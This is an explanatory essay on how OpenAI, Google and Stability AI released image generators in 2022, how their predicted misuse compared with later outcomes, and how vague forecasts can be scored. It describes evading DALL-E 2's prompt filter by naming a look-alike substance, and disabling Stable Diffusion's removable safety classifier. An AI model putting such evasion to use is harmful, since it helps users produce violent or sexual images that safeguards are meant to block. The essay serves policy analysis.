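# What the staged release of image generators showed about predicting misuse

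## What was released, to whom and when?

A text-to-image model produces an image within seconds from a written description, called a prompt. In 2022 these models became good enough to make pictures that could pass for photographs. OpenAI and Google, which had built two of the best, expected people to misuse them. OpenAI gave users access in stages, a practice called staged release, and Google gave the public no access. In August 2022 a start-up, Stability AI, published a comparable model, Stable Diffusion, which anyone could download and alter. OpenAI and Google had written down their fears beforehand, and these can now be compared with several years of outcomes. The episode is therefore a rare test of whether developers can predict the misuse of an AI system before they release it.

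### How the models work and where the safeguards sit

The image generators of 2022 were mostly diffusion models. To train one, engineers add random noise to a very large set of images and adjust the model until it can estimate the noise and subtract it. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time until an image remains. The prompt steers this process. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (Saharia, Chan and colleagues, 2022) describes how this works in Google's model, Imagen. A language model first turns the prompt into numbers that represent its meaning. At each step, the image model then estimates the noise twice, once with the prompt and once without it. The software exaggerates the difference between the two estimates by a chosen factor, which pulls the picture towards the description. The result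 is 64 pixels square, and two further models enlarge it to 1,024.

A model's weights are a large file of numbers that holds everything the model learned in training. With a hosted service, the weights stay on the company's computers, and users send their prompts through a website, an app or a programming interface. The company can see what people ask for, change its rules and close accounts. With open weights, anyone can download the file and run the model on their own machine. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) write in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that the developer then cannot recall existing copies, does not by default see how people use them, and cannot prevent fine-tuning. Fine-tuning means training the model further on a small set of new images, for example of one person.

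Developers can place safeguards at several points. They can remove pornographic or violent pictures from the training data, so that the model has few to learn from. A prompt filter can block a request before an image is generated, and an output classifier can block a finished image before the user sees it. *Move over, Photoshop* (Kahn, 2022) reported that OpenAI cleaned the training data for its 2022 model, DALL-E 2, and applied both rule-based filters and human review to the images. OpenAI's product page, *DALL·E 2*, stated that the company would not generate an image if its filters identified a prompt or an uploaded picture that might break its rules.

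A hosted service runs these checks on the company's machines, where users can't change them, while a downloaded package runs them on the user's own computer, as software the user can edit. Stability AI included an output classifier with Stable Diffusion, switched on by default. The company wrote in its announcement, *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, that users could readily adjust the classifier's settings. Casper, Christoffersen and Yew, three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote in an essay on the episode that users could simply disable it.

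### Staged release before image generators

OpenAI had first tried staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs of text. It built GPT-2 in four sizes, measured in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) gives the schedule. OpenAI released the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, in February. It released a version with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with about 1.5 billion, in November.

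OpenAI feared that people would use the larger versions of GPT-2 to generate fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abusive posts on social media. Larger versions generally wrote more reliably, so the company reasoned that it could watch how people used a small one before deciding whether to release the next. It also wanted to give the public time to adjust to machine-written text. Meanwhile, it shared the larger versions with researchers at four institutions, who studied, among other things, how easily GPT-2's text fooled readers and how extremists might exploit the model.

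OpenAI reported "minimal evidence of misuse" of GPT-2. Its staff had monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation, and found some people discussing how to misuse the model. They believed this discussion was mostly due to the press coverage in February, and it had declined by the middle of May. The people involved showed little technical understanding. The staff saw no direct misuse on public forums and no sign that anyone was writing code to misuse the model.

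This evidence is limited because OpenAI considered state-backed groups the most likely to have both the means and the motive, and such groups do not plan on public forums. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged this, and concluded only that low-skilled users were a less immediate threat than OpenAI had thought. They also expected that an easy-to-use interface would one day let unskilled people do harm with such models, but found it "hard to predict exactly when".

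Withholding the largest version of GPT-2 was meanwhile becoming less useful, because students at the Technical University of Munich and at Brown University had each replicated the model, and the Brown group had published its copy. By the end of the nine months, OpenAI accepted that determined people could rebuild the model even if it withheld the original.

Irene Solaiman, the lead author of that account, later moved to Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. There Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, arranged the options open to a developer in six levels:

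- Fully closed: nobody outside the developer can use the system, although the developer may announce that it exists. Her examples include Imagen.
- Gradual or staged: the developer widens access over time and studies the risks between stages, as OpenAI did with GPT-2.
- Hosted: outsiders use the model through the developer's own interface and can do little more than enter a prompt and look at the result.
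- Cloud or programming-interface access: other companies can connect their own software to the model, and sometimes fine-tune it, while the developer can still track what they do.
- Downloadable: outsiders get the weights, but not every other component. The training data, for instance, may stay private.
- Fully open: outsiders get everything, including the training data.

Systems further down this list are easier for outsiders to audit, but their developers have less control over misuse. A system can also change level, as DALL-E 2 did when it gained a programming interface seven months after it began as a hosted service.

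### The sequence in 2022

OpenAI introduced the first DALL-E in January 2021. Its images were cartoonish, often with a plain background, and it attracted far less concern than DALL-E 2. Before launching DALL-E 2, OpenAI had people try to make it misbehave, a practice called red teaming. According to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022), OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers to do this in February 2022, and one of their main suggestions was to start with trusted users only.

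When OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 on 6 April 2022, about 400 people could use it, and only for non-commercial purposes. Analytics India Magazine's *Why is OpenAI slow in releasing its innovation to public* lists them as 200 employees, a few researchers, ten creative professionals and 165 "company friends", who included board members, some Microsoft staff, and friends and relatives of employees. About nine in ten of the first users therefore worked for OpenAI or had ties to it. The company kept the group small so that its staff could look through the images and study potential misuse.

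OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *DALL•E 2*, a blog post published the same day, that the company wanted to work out with researchers and artists how to minimise the downsides, and to give people some time to adapt. He hoped to launch a product that summer. But Miles Brundage, OpenAI's head of policy research, told Vox that some of the company's researchers wanted to release the model because they could see others catching up.

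Access then widened quickly. On 18 May, OpenAI announced that it would admit up to 1,000 people a week from its waitlist (Jang, *DALL·E 2 research preview update*, 2022). Michigan Public (2022) reported that OpenAI limited users in the research phase to 50 images a day to spare its servers. On 20 July the service entered beta, and users could buy extra images and sell what they made. OpenAI said it would invite a million people over the following weeks (*DALL·E now available in beta*, 2022). It dropped the waitlist on 28 September (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI removes waitlist for DALL-E 2, its powerful text-to-image AI generator*, 2022), by which time more than 1.5 million people were using the service.

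OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) ends with a short history that puts the start of weekly admissions in April and the beta in June. The company's posts dated May and July show that both dates are a month too early.

Google described Imagen in May 2022. Saharia and colleagues tested it against DALL-E 2 and other models on 200 prompts. Human raters who saw sets of images from two models side by side preferred Imagen for both image quality and match to the prompt. Google ran the comparison itself, but the result gives some idea of what the company was holding back. On the project's website, Google Research cited the risk of misuse and wrote that it had "decided not to release code or a public demo".

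Midjourney, a small company, instead offered its own image generator as a hosted service. Users entered prompts through a bot on the chat platform Discord or on a web page, and the company kept the model's weights private.

Stability AI, a London company, developed Stable Diffusion with researchers at LMU Munich and the software company Runway. Its release also began in stages. More than 10,000 testers tried the model through Discord, and the news site ActuIA reported that on 10 August the company announced it would make the model available to about 1,000 researchers. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* said the model drew on insights from earlier work, including DALL-E 2 and Imagen. OpenAI and Google had not released the weights of those models, but both had published papers on their methods. The announcement also stressed that Stable Diffusion needed less than 10 gigabytes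 of graphics memory, so people could run it on a good home computer.

The staged plan did not hold, as someone leaked the weights before Stability AI had finished vetting who should have them. Accounts of the timing differ slightly. Solaiman puts the leak 12 days after the first hosted release, while Casper and colleagues say the weights were circulating a few days before the official release. Stability AI's *Celebrating one year of Stable Diffusion* gives the official date as 22 August 2022. A week later, the programmer Simon Willison (2022) contrasted the release with DALL-E in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, writing that "they released the whole thing". The licence made users responsible for lawful and ethical use.

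From the announcement of DALL-E 2 to the release of Stable Diffusion is 138 days: 24 left in April, 31 in May, 30 in June, 31 in July and 22 in August. Casper and colleagues start instead from 13 April, their date for OpenAI's technical paper, which would make it 131. On either count OpenAI had about half the time it had taken over GPT-2. Access widened in this order:

| Date in 2022 | Step | Days since 6 April |
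|---|---|---|
| 6 April | OpenAI announces DALL-E 2; about 400 people have access | 0 |
| 18 May | OpenAI begins adding up to 1,000 people a week | 42 |
| 20 July | DALL-E 2 enters beta, with a million invitations to follow | 105 |
| 10 August | Stability AI announces access for researchers | 126 |
| 22 August | Stability AI releases Stable Diffusion's weights to the public | 138 |
| 28 September | OpenAI drops the DALL-E 2 waitlist | 175 |
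| 3 November | OpenAI opens DALL-E 2 to other companies' software | 211 |

OpenAI was still admitting people to DALL-E 2 from a waitlist when Stable Diffusion's weights became public, and it kept the waitlist for another 37 days. People still waiting in August could instead download Stable Diffusion and use it without a company reviewing their prompts. OpenAI attributed the end of the waitlist to better filters and what it had learned from users. Competition may also have played a part, though OpenAI did not mention it.

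### After 2022

Stability AI reported that Stable Diffusion had gained more than 10 million users within two months, and by October 2023 the company had published three more versions of the model. OpenAI stayed with hosted services and opened DALL-E 2 to outside developers on 3 November 2022. More than 3 million people were using it at the time, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022).

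DALL-E 3 followed in October 2023. OpenAI published its system card, an account of the model's risks, tests and safeguards, on 3 October. Users could now request images through the company's chatbot, ChatGPT, which added a layer of protection in front of the image model. According to the *DALL·E 3 System Card*, classifiers check the conversation for forbidden requests, and lists of blocked words catch others. ChatGPT then rewrites the user's text and removes the names of public figures before passing it to the image model.

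Google eventually offered Imagen too, as a hosted product for businesses. Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen* describes its built-in safety filters. In March 2025 OpenAI built image generation into GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, so one model handled both conversation and images. OpenAI still staged the release of products it considered riskier. When it launched Sora 2, a video generator, in September 2025, it began with a limited number of invitations and, according to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card*, restricted uploads of photographs of real-looking people.

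## What misuse was predicted before release?

In April 2022, when about 400 people could use DALL-E 2, OpenAI published a document on the harms the model might cause. In May, Google explained why it was withholding Imagen. Both companies had written what researchers call a pre-deployment risk assessment, a judgement made before wide release of how a system may cause harm. Readers can compare an assessment with later events only where it is specific. It may name the harm, the victims, the people responsible and their method, and it may state how common the harm will be, when it will begin and how likely it is.

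### OpenAI's risk document

Pamela Mishkin, Lama Ahmad, Miles Brundage and two colleagues wrote OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 Preview - Risks and Limitations*. Their main prediction, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, was that "without sufficient guardrails" people could use models like DALL-E 2 to make "a wide range of deceptive and otherwise harmful content". They added that such models could change how people judge the authenticity of content in general.

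The prediction depends on the guardrails, meaning the filters, rules and monitoring around a model. If people did little harm with DALL-E 2, the guardrails may have worked or the danger may have been small from the start, and the prediction is consistent with both. Stable Diffusion gives a better test because it had weak guardrails. Its users could switch off the output classifier.

OpenAI sorted the risks under six headings:

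- explicit content
- bias and representation
- harassment, bullying and exploitation
- disinformation and misinformation
- economic effects
- copyright and trademarks

Some of these harms can occur without ill intent. For example, DALL-E 2 drew mostly women when asked for nurses and mostly men when asked for chief executives. Deliberate misuse falls mainly under explicit content, harassment and disinformation.

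OpenAI reported a weakness in its safeguards against explicit content, which it had already found in testing. It had removed violent, hateful and adult pictures from the training data, and its prompt filter blocked requests for such images, but users could describe something that merely looked like the forbidden thing. For example, the filter would block a request for a man with blood all over his shirt but allow one with ketchup instead, although the two pictures would look much the same. This prediction of filter evasion, which means getting a forbidden image from a model despite its filters, is one of the most specific in the document because it explains how the evasion works. It does not indicate how often ordinary users would try this or how explicit the results would be.

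OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* says that without a filter for violent and sexual pictures, the model would learn to produce graphic or explicit images. OpenAI had trained it on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet, after removing some and giving others more or less weight. Comparing models trained on filtered and unfiltered data would test the claim. According to Vox, OpenAI's researchers wanted to remove sexual content because it could harm women disproportionately, but the filtered model then generated fewer images of women overall.

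OpenAI warned that people could use DALL-E 2 to harass others by editing real photographs. The model could erase part of a picture and fill the gap with something new, a technique called inpainting. It kept textures, shadows and reflections consistent, so viewers could find the change hard to spot. People could already do this with Photoshop, but it took more time and skill, so OpenAI was predicting that an existing form of abuse would become easier. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), a survey of models that combine text with other media, draws on the OpenAI document and describes inpainting as worsening both harassment and disinformation. It also lists bias and copyright among the main concerns.

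OpenAI worried that people would create disinformation with realistic pictures, either by editing a photograph or by generating an image from scratch. To guard against this, the service refused prompts with political content, and OpenAI said it had used "advanced techniques" to prevent photorealistic images of real people's faces, including those of public figures.

Nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII) means sexual images of a real person that are made or shared without consent. It fits two of OpenAI's headings, explicit content and harassment, but the headings did not indicate which harm would be most common. Some evidence already existed. In a November 2022 essay criticising both OpenAI and Stability AI, Casper, Christoffersen and Yew cited an estimate that 96% of deepfake videos online were pornographic and that almost all of these featured women. They also cited a 2019 study that had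 found about 15,000 deepfakes online. These figures covered videos made with older tools, so they could not show how people would use a text-to-image model, but they were a reason to expect sexual misuse to come before political misuse. Casper and colleagues observed that politicians and researchers had concentrated on misinformation, and suggested that this was because people in power had more to fear from it.

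### The red team's advice

OpenAI followed its red team's advice to begin with trusted users. This was a change from its approach to GPT-3, its earlier text generator, when it let vetted businesses build commercial products while scholars were still examining the model for bias. Sandhini Agarwal of OpenAI's policy team had told Vox the year before that the company might need to stop doing both at once.

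Wired reported that several of the red teamers also wanted OpenAI to release DALL-E 2 without the ability to generate faces. OpenAI let the model draw faces of people who did not exist, but it tried to block realistic faces of real people and refused uploaded photographs that contained realistic faces. In OpenAI's May 2022 update, Jang said the company had also asked early users not to share photorealistic images that included faces.

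OpenAI later relaxed its rule on uploads. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI lets DALL-E users upload and edit people’s faces* (2022) reported on 20 September that users could now upload and edit pictures of real faces. OpenAI said it had built new techniques to detect and respond to misuse. Stable Diffusion had by then been available for download for about four weeks, so people could edit faces with a comparable model even if OpenAI refused their uploads.

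Each piece of advice implied a prediction. Starting with trusted users makes sense if strangers would do more harm, and removing faces makes sense if most of the serious harm would fall on people viewers could recognise. The red team's advice on faces was more specific than OpenAI's six headings because it identified one ability of the model as the main source of danger.

Brundage defended the limited release to Vox. "There's a lot you can't predict," he said, so it was valuable to "get in contact with reality". On this view, the risk document was a first draft that OpenAI would revise as people used the model. Vox's reporter doubted that this justified a launch, since researchers already knew about many of the recurring problems in AI systems. Both had a point, since in April 2022 OpenAI knew the main categories of harm but not how large each would become. Most of the first users had ties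 to the company, so their behavior was a poor guide to what malicious strangers would do.

### Warnings in the technical papers

OpenAI's researchers described how DALL-E 2 works in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022) and briefly discussed its risks near the end. They wrote that DALL-E 2 was riskier than GLIDE, their previous image generator, because it performed better. They expected that as the technology matured, its images would carry fewer signs that a machine had made them, and people would more easily mistake generated images for real ones "and vice versa". They were therefore also predicting that people would dismiss genuine photographs as fakes.

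The researchers also wrote that any assessment should consider the model's training data, its guardrails, the setting in which people use it and who has access. They referred readers to Mishkin and colleagues for an assessment of DALL-E 2. OpenAI had trained the public version for longer than the models described in the paper, and on a larger set of images that it had filtered for safety. Mishkin and colleagues were therefore assessing one hosted service, and their findings could apply to another company's model only where the conditions were similar.

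In the newspaper report *AI-generated images, like DALL-E, spark rival brands and controversy*, Wael Abd-Almageed, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, made a much stronger prediction about trust. He said that once the line between truth and fake had eroded, "everything will become fake" and people would be unable to believe anything. Taken literally, this is wrong if people still trust even one photograph. It is more useful as a warning that trust in images would fall sharply, but he did not say how to measure trust or how far it would fall.

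Misuse played a smaller part in Google's decision to withhold Imagen than the short statement on its website suggests. In their paper on Imagen, Saharia and colleagues mentioned deliberate misuse only briefly, naming harassment and the spread of misinformation, and wrote far more about bias and training data. About 400 million of their image and caption pairs came from LAION-400M, a public dataset collected from the web. Abeba Birhane and two colleagues had audited that dataset in 2021 and found pornographic images, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. Google had filtered part of its training data, but its researchers concluded from the audit that Imagen was "not suitable for public use at this time".

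The Imagen researchers' own small tests gave them further reasons for caution. Imagen tended to draw people with lighter skin and to follow Western gender stereotypes when it showed people at work. Its images of people were also less realistic than its images of other subjects. Human raters compared an Imagen picture with a real photograph and chose the one that looked more real, so they would choose a perfect imitation half of the time. They chose Imagen's picture in about 39% of comparisons overall, and in about 44% when the researchers left out images of people.

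Saharia and colleagues counted the model's weakness at drawing people among their reasons not to release it. That weakness also offered some protection, because it made the model less useful for faking a photograph of someone. DALL-E 2 was similarly weak at writing. Its developers showed that it garbled the words when they asked for a sign reading "deep learning", and a convincing forged document needs legible text. Neither paper estimates how soon better models would overcome these weaknesses. Such an estimate would have helped readers judge when particular misuses would become practical.

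### What the optimists expected

The same companies also predicted benefits, in equally general terms. OpenAI hoped that DALL-E 2 would help people express themselves creatively and expected it to help researchers understand how advanced AI systems see the world. Saharia and colleagues thought text-to-image models could extend existing image editing and lead to new tools for creative professionals. A writer at the technology newsletter Platformer predicted far more after a week with DALL-E 2. *How DALL-E could power a creative revolution* placed the model among the rare technologies that divide the world into before and after.

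Stability AI made the boldest forecast of this kind, writing in its August 2022 launch announcement that Stable Diffusion would empower "billions of people" to create art within seconds. This ambition helps explain why the company released the model openly, since a model that was free to download and ran on a good home computer could reach more people than one with a waitlist.

Stability AI relied mainly on its users to prevent misuse. When it published the weights, it said it hoped everyone would use the model in an ethical, moral and legal manner. Besides the licence and the removable classifier, it had planned to give the weights only to people who signed up with an email address and a reason, but the leak made this pointless. Casper and colleagues found these measures mostly ineffective and thought their failure was foreseeable. Their criticism of the classifier is strong, because anyone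 unwilling to keep it could remove it.

Casper and colleagues also doubted the benefits. They were "not convinced of any fundamental social benefits" from general-purpose image generators beyond entertainment, and did not think entertainment could outweigh the harm to victims of sexual deepfakes. In the comments on the essay, one reader challenged this by imagining a critic in the 1910s who rejected film because it was merely entertaining and could spread propaganda. The essay's defenders answered that a person of that time could easily have foreseen film's uses in education and communication, and asked the reader to name similar uses for image generators. Another reader suggested that pictures could replace slides full of text, and that researchers could illustrate a paper with clear explanatory graphics without spending five times as long on it. The essay's defenders welcomed the idea but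 suggested that a model trained on a narrower set of images would do this with less risk.

The reader who suggested these uses also pointed out that governments do not restrict cameras just because people use them for voyeurism. This reader took no position on deepfakes and asked only that the decision be based on weighing the harms against the benefits. Another reader argued for regulating how people use image generators rather than the technology itself, and suggested that the law treat deepfake pornography like other sexual assaults. This reader's example was gene editing, where governments control the applications but welcome research on the technique. Such an approach depends on whether police can find offenders and courts punish them. Casper and colleagues were pessimistic because police had told some victims simply to "go offline".

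Both sides also lacked an estimate of how many people image generators would harm. The reader who had raised the example of film asked whether the number would be 100 a year, and complained that the essay contained no estimate. The reply cited the 2019 count of deepfakes, but neither side could use that count to predict the number of victims.

### The prediction of imitation

Mishkin and colleagues also warned that, even if the DALL-E 2 preview did no direct harm, its demonstration of the technology "could motivate various actors to increase their investment in related technologies and tactics". Vox quoted this warning, and its reporter took it to mean that OpenAI knew its launch might spur others to release their own versions sooner.

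Casper and colleagues took nearly the opposite view of the same document. They found it odd that OpenAI had not meaningfully discussed "copycat" models, meaning imitations of DALL-E 2. They acknowledged one "cursory mention", a different sentence about how DALL-E 2 may accelerate both good and bad uses of image generation. Later in the essay, they wrote that OpenAI had "failed to make any mention of copycatting".

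That later statement is wrong, as the sentence in Vox shows, but their milder criticism is fair. Mishkin and colleagues wrote of "various actors" without naming any, and the word "tactics" suggests that they may have been thinking of propagandists as well as rival developers. The warning leaves out two steps that proved decisive. Another developer had to match DALL-E 2 closely enough to attract its users, and then publish the weights so that no company's filters applied. A government or a charity for victims of abuse could have taken the warning seriously and still not have known to prepare for a downloadable model.

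OpenAI had enough information to make a more exact forecast. Two groups of students had replicated GPT-2 before OpenAI finished releasing it in 2019. Casper and colleagues write that others had also copied GPT-3, for example with the language model BLOOM. Some OpenAI researchers had also noticed competitors catching up on image generation. Vox quoted a recent paper from Anthropic, another AI company, which called the economic incentives to build large models and the prestige of announcing them "quite strong".

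Stable Diffusion's weights became public 138 days after OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, and there is some evidence that the announcement helped bring this about. Casper and colleagues report that Stability AI confirmed DALL-E 2 was a main source of inspiration. They argue that a successful demonstration makes an imitation easier to fund, even if the developer keeps every detail secret, because investors then know it is possible.

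However, much of the groundwork for Stable Diffusion predated DALL-E 2. Stable Diffusion uses latent diffusion, which removes noise from a compressed version of the image and so needs less computing power. Robin Rombach and four colleagues published this method in December 2021, four months before DALL-E 2 appeared. OpenAI's researchers cited it in their own paper, and Google compared Imagen with it in tests. The LAION-400M dataset was also public. And 138 days is a short time to start such a project, find the money, train the model and release it. DALL-E 2 probably sped up or enlarged work that was already likely to happen.

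As predicted, others soon built and released similar models. It is much less certain that they did so because of OpenAI's demonstration, as Mishkin and colleagues had suggested.

In their essay, Casper and colleagues accepted that image generators for offensive content were "probably always inevitable", but objected that they had arrived too soon, before lawmakers and safety researchers could prepare. One reader replied that if OpenAI had not worked on the technology, someone else would have. Someone defending the essay disagreed that the result would have been similar. The answer depends on how many months DALL-E 2 saved its imitators, which nobody estimated.

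Google described Imagen in May 2022 in a paper by Saharia and colleagues, who called DALL-E 2 "concurrent" work. This implies that they started without waiting for OpenAI's results. If OpenAI had kept DALL-E 2 secret, Google might still have provided a similar demonstration within two months. Secrecy by one company would then have delayed the demonstration only briefly, although secrecy by both might have delayed it longer.

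Staged release gave OpenAI at most 138 days to learn from its users, and the public the same time to prepare, before a comparable model was available outside any company's control. DALL-E 2 was still a research preview for the first 105 of those days. After August, OpenAI could still prevent misuse of its own service, but its warnings were about "models like DALL·E 2", and its safeguards covered only DALL-E 2 itself. By October, safeguards varied widely between systems. The World Economic Forum's *Artificial intelligence image generators bring delight* (2022) noted that only some had rules such as a ban on images of public figures.

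### Lists from later models

OpenAI's system card for DALL-E 3 came about 18 months after the first risk document. By then OpenAI could draw on experience with DALL-E 2 and on what people had done with Stable Diffusion. The card covers racy content, misinformation and images of public figures, all of which had concerned the company in 2022. It also reports test results for some safeguards, which give later researchers something more definite to check.

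Google's list changed more. *Imagen 3* (August 2024) separated deliberate misuse from failures during innocent use. It listed disinformation, fraud and hate content as misuse. Compared with the reasons given in 2022, fraud was new and harassment was missing from this summary. The paper mentioned sexual content under failures during innocent use, noting that some models had made oversexualised pictures of women and girls. Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) does not fit that category, because the person making it usually intends the result. The stated benefits had become more concrete, with businesses testing ideas quickly and more people taking part in visual art.

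### The predictions side by side

The table below lists the main predictions from 2022, including the hopeful ones. A dash means the forecast did not cover that point. "Users" means the developer worried about people using its service but did not say which ones.

| Source | Predicted effect | Who is affected | Who causes it | Route | Scale | Date | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI risk document | Violent or sexual images | Women especially, for sexual images | Users | Harmless words for things that look alike | — | — | — |
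| OpenAI risk document | Harassment and exploitation | People in photographs | Users | Editing real photographs | — | — | — |
| OpenAI risk document | Disinformation and less trust in images | The public | Users | Realistic new or edited images | — | — | — |
| OpenAI risk document | Investment in similar technology | — | "Various actors" | Seeing what DALL-E 2 can do | — | — | — |
| OpenAI on training data | A model that makes graphic or explicit images | — | Developers | Unfiltered training data | — | — | Certain, if nobody filters the data |
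| DALL-E 2 paper | Confusion of real and generated images | — | — | Fewer signs of machine origin | — | — | — |
| Saharia and colleagues | Harassment and misinformation | — | — | Unrestricted access | — | — | — |
| Abd-Almageed | Loss of all trust | Everyone | — | No clear line between true and fake | Everything | — | Certain |
| OpenAI | Creative expression | Users | — | Making images from prompts | — | — | — |
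| Saharia and colleagues | New creative tools | Creative professionals | — | Better image editing | — | — | — |
| Platformer | A creative revolution | — | — | Making images from prompts | World-changing | — | — |
| Stability AI | Art within seconds | Users | Stability AI | A free model for home computers | Billions of people | — | Certain |

None of the forecasts in the table has a date, so nobody can show that any of them failed to come true on time. Stable Diffusion had 10 million users in its first two months, far fewer than the billions Stability AI forecast, but the company had set no deadline. Forecasters who indicated a scale used figures or phrases too large to be of much practical use. None gave a numerical probability. Three forecasts are worded as certainties, and only the one about training data states a condition that researchers could test in an experiment.

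The warnings are most informative about how misuse would happen. OpenAI described how people would get around a prompt filter and why inpainting would help someone who wanted to humiliate another person. The warnings are much less informative about who would cause the harm. "Users" could mean a former partner, the owner of a commercial website or a foreign government. They have different motives and resources, and a safeguard that stops one of them may not stop another.

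## How can a warning without a probability be scored?

OpenAI's main warning about DALL-E 2 described what people could do with such a model, so it would have been true even if nobody had ever used one to do harm. Most of the warnings from 2022 have the same form. Judging how good they were requires first deciding what would have counted as being wrong.

### The trouble with "could"

American intelligence analysts ran into this problem in 1951, when they wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials who had agreed on the phrase, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a reader at the State Department asked him what odds he had in mind. Kent had been thinking of about 65%, much higher than the reader had assumed. He then asked his colleagues, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

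Kent then drew up a scale on which "probable" meant about 75% and "almost certain" about 93%. He gave "possible" no number because it covered everything between impossible and certain. He wrote, for example, that it is possible for any horse in the starting gate to win, even one with three legs. He listed "could" as a synonym for "possible".

Readers do not agree on a number for "could" either. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark reported asking 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers to turn the word into a percentage. They most often chose 50%, but only 60% of the analysts and 56% of the policy officers came within ten percentage points of that. Wark required at least 70% for a consensus. For "probably", 90% of the analysts came within ten points of the most common answer.

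Kent accepted "possible" for an important event whose chances nobody can estimate, because the word may prompt readers to prepare. This is a reasonable defence of OpenAI, which had little experience of how the public would use DALL-E 2. But such a warning cannot show that its author is good at forecasting. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, said of famous pundits that there is "no way of assessing accuracy" unless they specify the conditions, a time frame and a likelihood. OpenAI had specified a condition, but no time frame or likelihood.

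### Why a long list earns no credit

Weather forecasters count a hit when an event they predicted occurs, a miss when an event they did not predict occurs, and a false alarm when a predicted event does not occur. CAWCR, an Australian weather research centre, has a guide to checking forecasts that uses an invented year in which it rained on 105 days. The forecasters predicted rain on 120 days and were right on 82 of them. They caught 78% of the rainy days, and 32% of their rain forecasts were false alarms. If they had predicted rain every day, they would have caught every rainy day, but 71% of their forecasts would have been false alarms.

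An author who lists every harm anyone can think of is like a forecaster who predicts rain every day, but is harder to prove wrong. When a listed harm fails to occur, the author can point out that they only wrote that it "could" occur, so readers can count the hits but not the false alarms.

A long list of possible harms can be useful as a checklist. CAWCR notes that forecasters may deliberately overpredict fog at airports because missing it has such serious consequences, and a developer choosing which filters to build has similar reasons to consider unlikely harms. But such a list isn't evidence that its author could tell the likely harms from the unlikely ones.

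A forecast can also be right without showing skill, which the guide defines as accuracy relative to a simple reference forecast, such as chance or the assumption that nothing will change. In April 2022, anyone could safely predict that people would make sexual deepfakes, because they had been doing so for years.

### Five tests for a prediction

Readers can still compare a worded warning with later events by asking five questions about it:

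- Did the forecaster name the right kind of harm? "Sexual images of real people" is specific enough to check, while "harmful content" covers almost anything.
- Did the forecaster name the victims? Film stars, politicians and schoolchildren need different kinds of protection.
- Did the forecaster describe the route, meaning the tool and the steps by which someone would cause the harm?
- Did the forecaster indicate the scale, at least well enough to separate hundreds of victims from millions?
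- Did the forecaster give the timing, meaning a period in which the harm would begin or reach that scale?

A forecaster gets credit only for claims that could have turned out wrong. A warning that gives no date therefore gets no credit for timing, but the omission doesn't count as an error.

This forecast, with invented figures, could pass all five: "Within a year of the release of a downloadable image generator, people will fine-tune it on photographs from social media and make sexual images of at least 10,000 women who are not famous." No developer published anything like this in 2022. The vagueness extended beyond image generators. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) found that AI researchers varied in how specific they were about the effects of their own work.

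### Scoring forecasts that have numbers

If OpenAI had attached probabilities to its warnings, anyone could now calculate its Brier score. This is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ(p − x)²

Here n is the number of forecasts and p is the probability the forecaster gave to an event. The outcome, x, is 1 if the event occurred and 0 otherwise. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1.

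In this invented example, a forecaster gives three events probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8, and the first and third occur. The table compares this forecaster with one who always says 0.5 and another who always says 0.9.

| Event | Outcome | Varied forecasts | Always 0.5 | Always 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Occurs | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| 2 | Does not occur | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
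| 3 | Occurs | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Average | | 0.137 | 0.25 | 0.277 |

Someone who gives every event a probability of 0.9 and is right about two out of three does worse than someone who always says 0.5, because squaring the gap between forecast and outcome penalizes a confident mistake heavily.

The meteorologist Glenn Brier wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by stating a probability they did not believe. If an event's true probability is q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is smallest when p equals q. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, added the squared errors for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are double those in the table. In his example of ten real forecasts, it rained three times. The forecaster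 scored 0.19, while someone who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42.

A handful of events is not enough to rank forecasters. If the second event in the table had also occurred, the varied forecasts would have scored 0.07, and the person who always said 0.9 would have won with 0.01. OpenAI's list also had few main harms, so even good probabilities for them would have been only weak evidence of skill.

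One way to score the 2022 warnings is to assign probabilities to them now. If "could" means 50%, as Wark's respondents most often thought, the score is 0.25 whatever happens. Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012) used a more careful method in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*. They took 237 predicted events from 14 documents on international politics and asked several readers what probability the documents implied for each event. Other people, who had not seen the documents, judged whether the events had occurred. When two of these judges both gave a verdict, they agreed 79% of the time.

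The documents were fairly well calibrated. Events that readers took to be about 80% likely, say, happened roughly that often. On average, the implied probability differed from the observed frequency by 11 percentage points. But Lehner and colleagues thought error scores meant little for such documents, because the people who write them leave out easy predictions and prefer to write about things they expect to happen.

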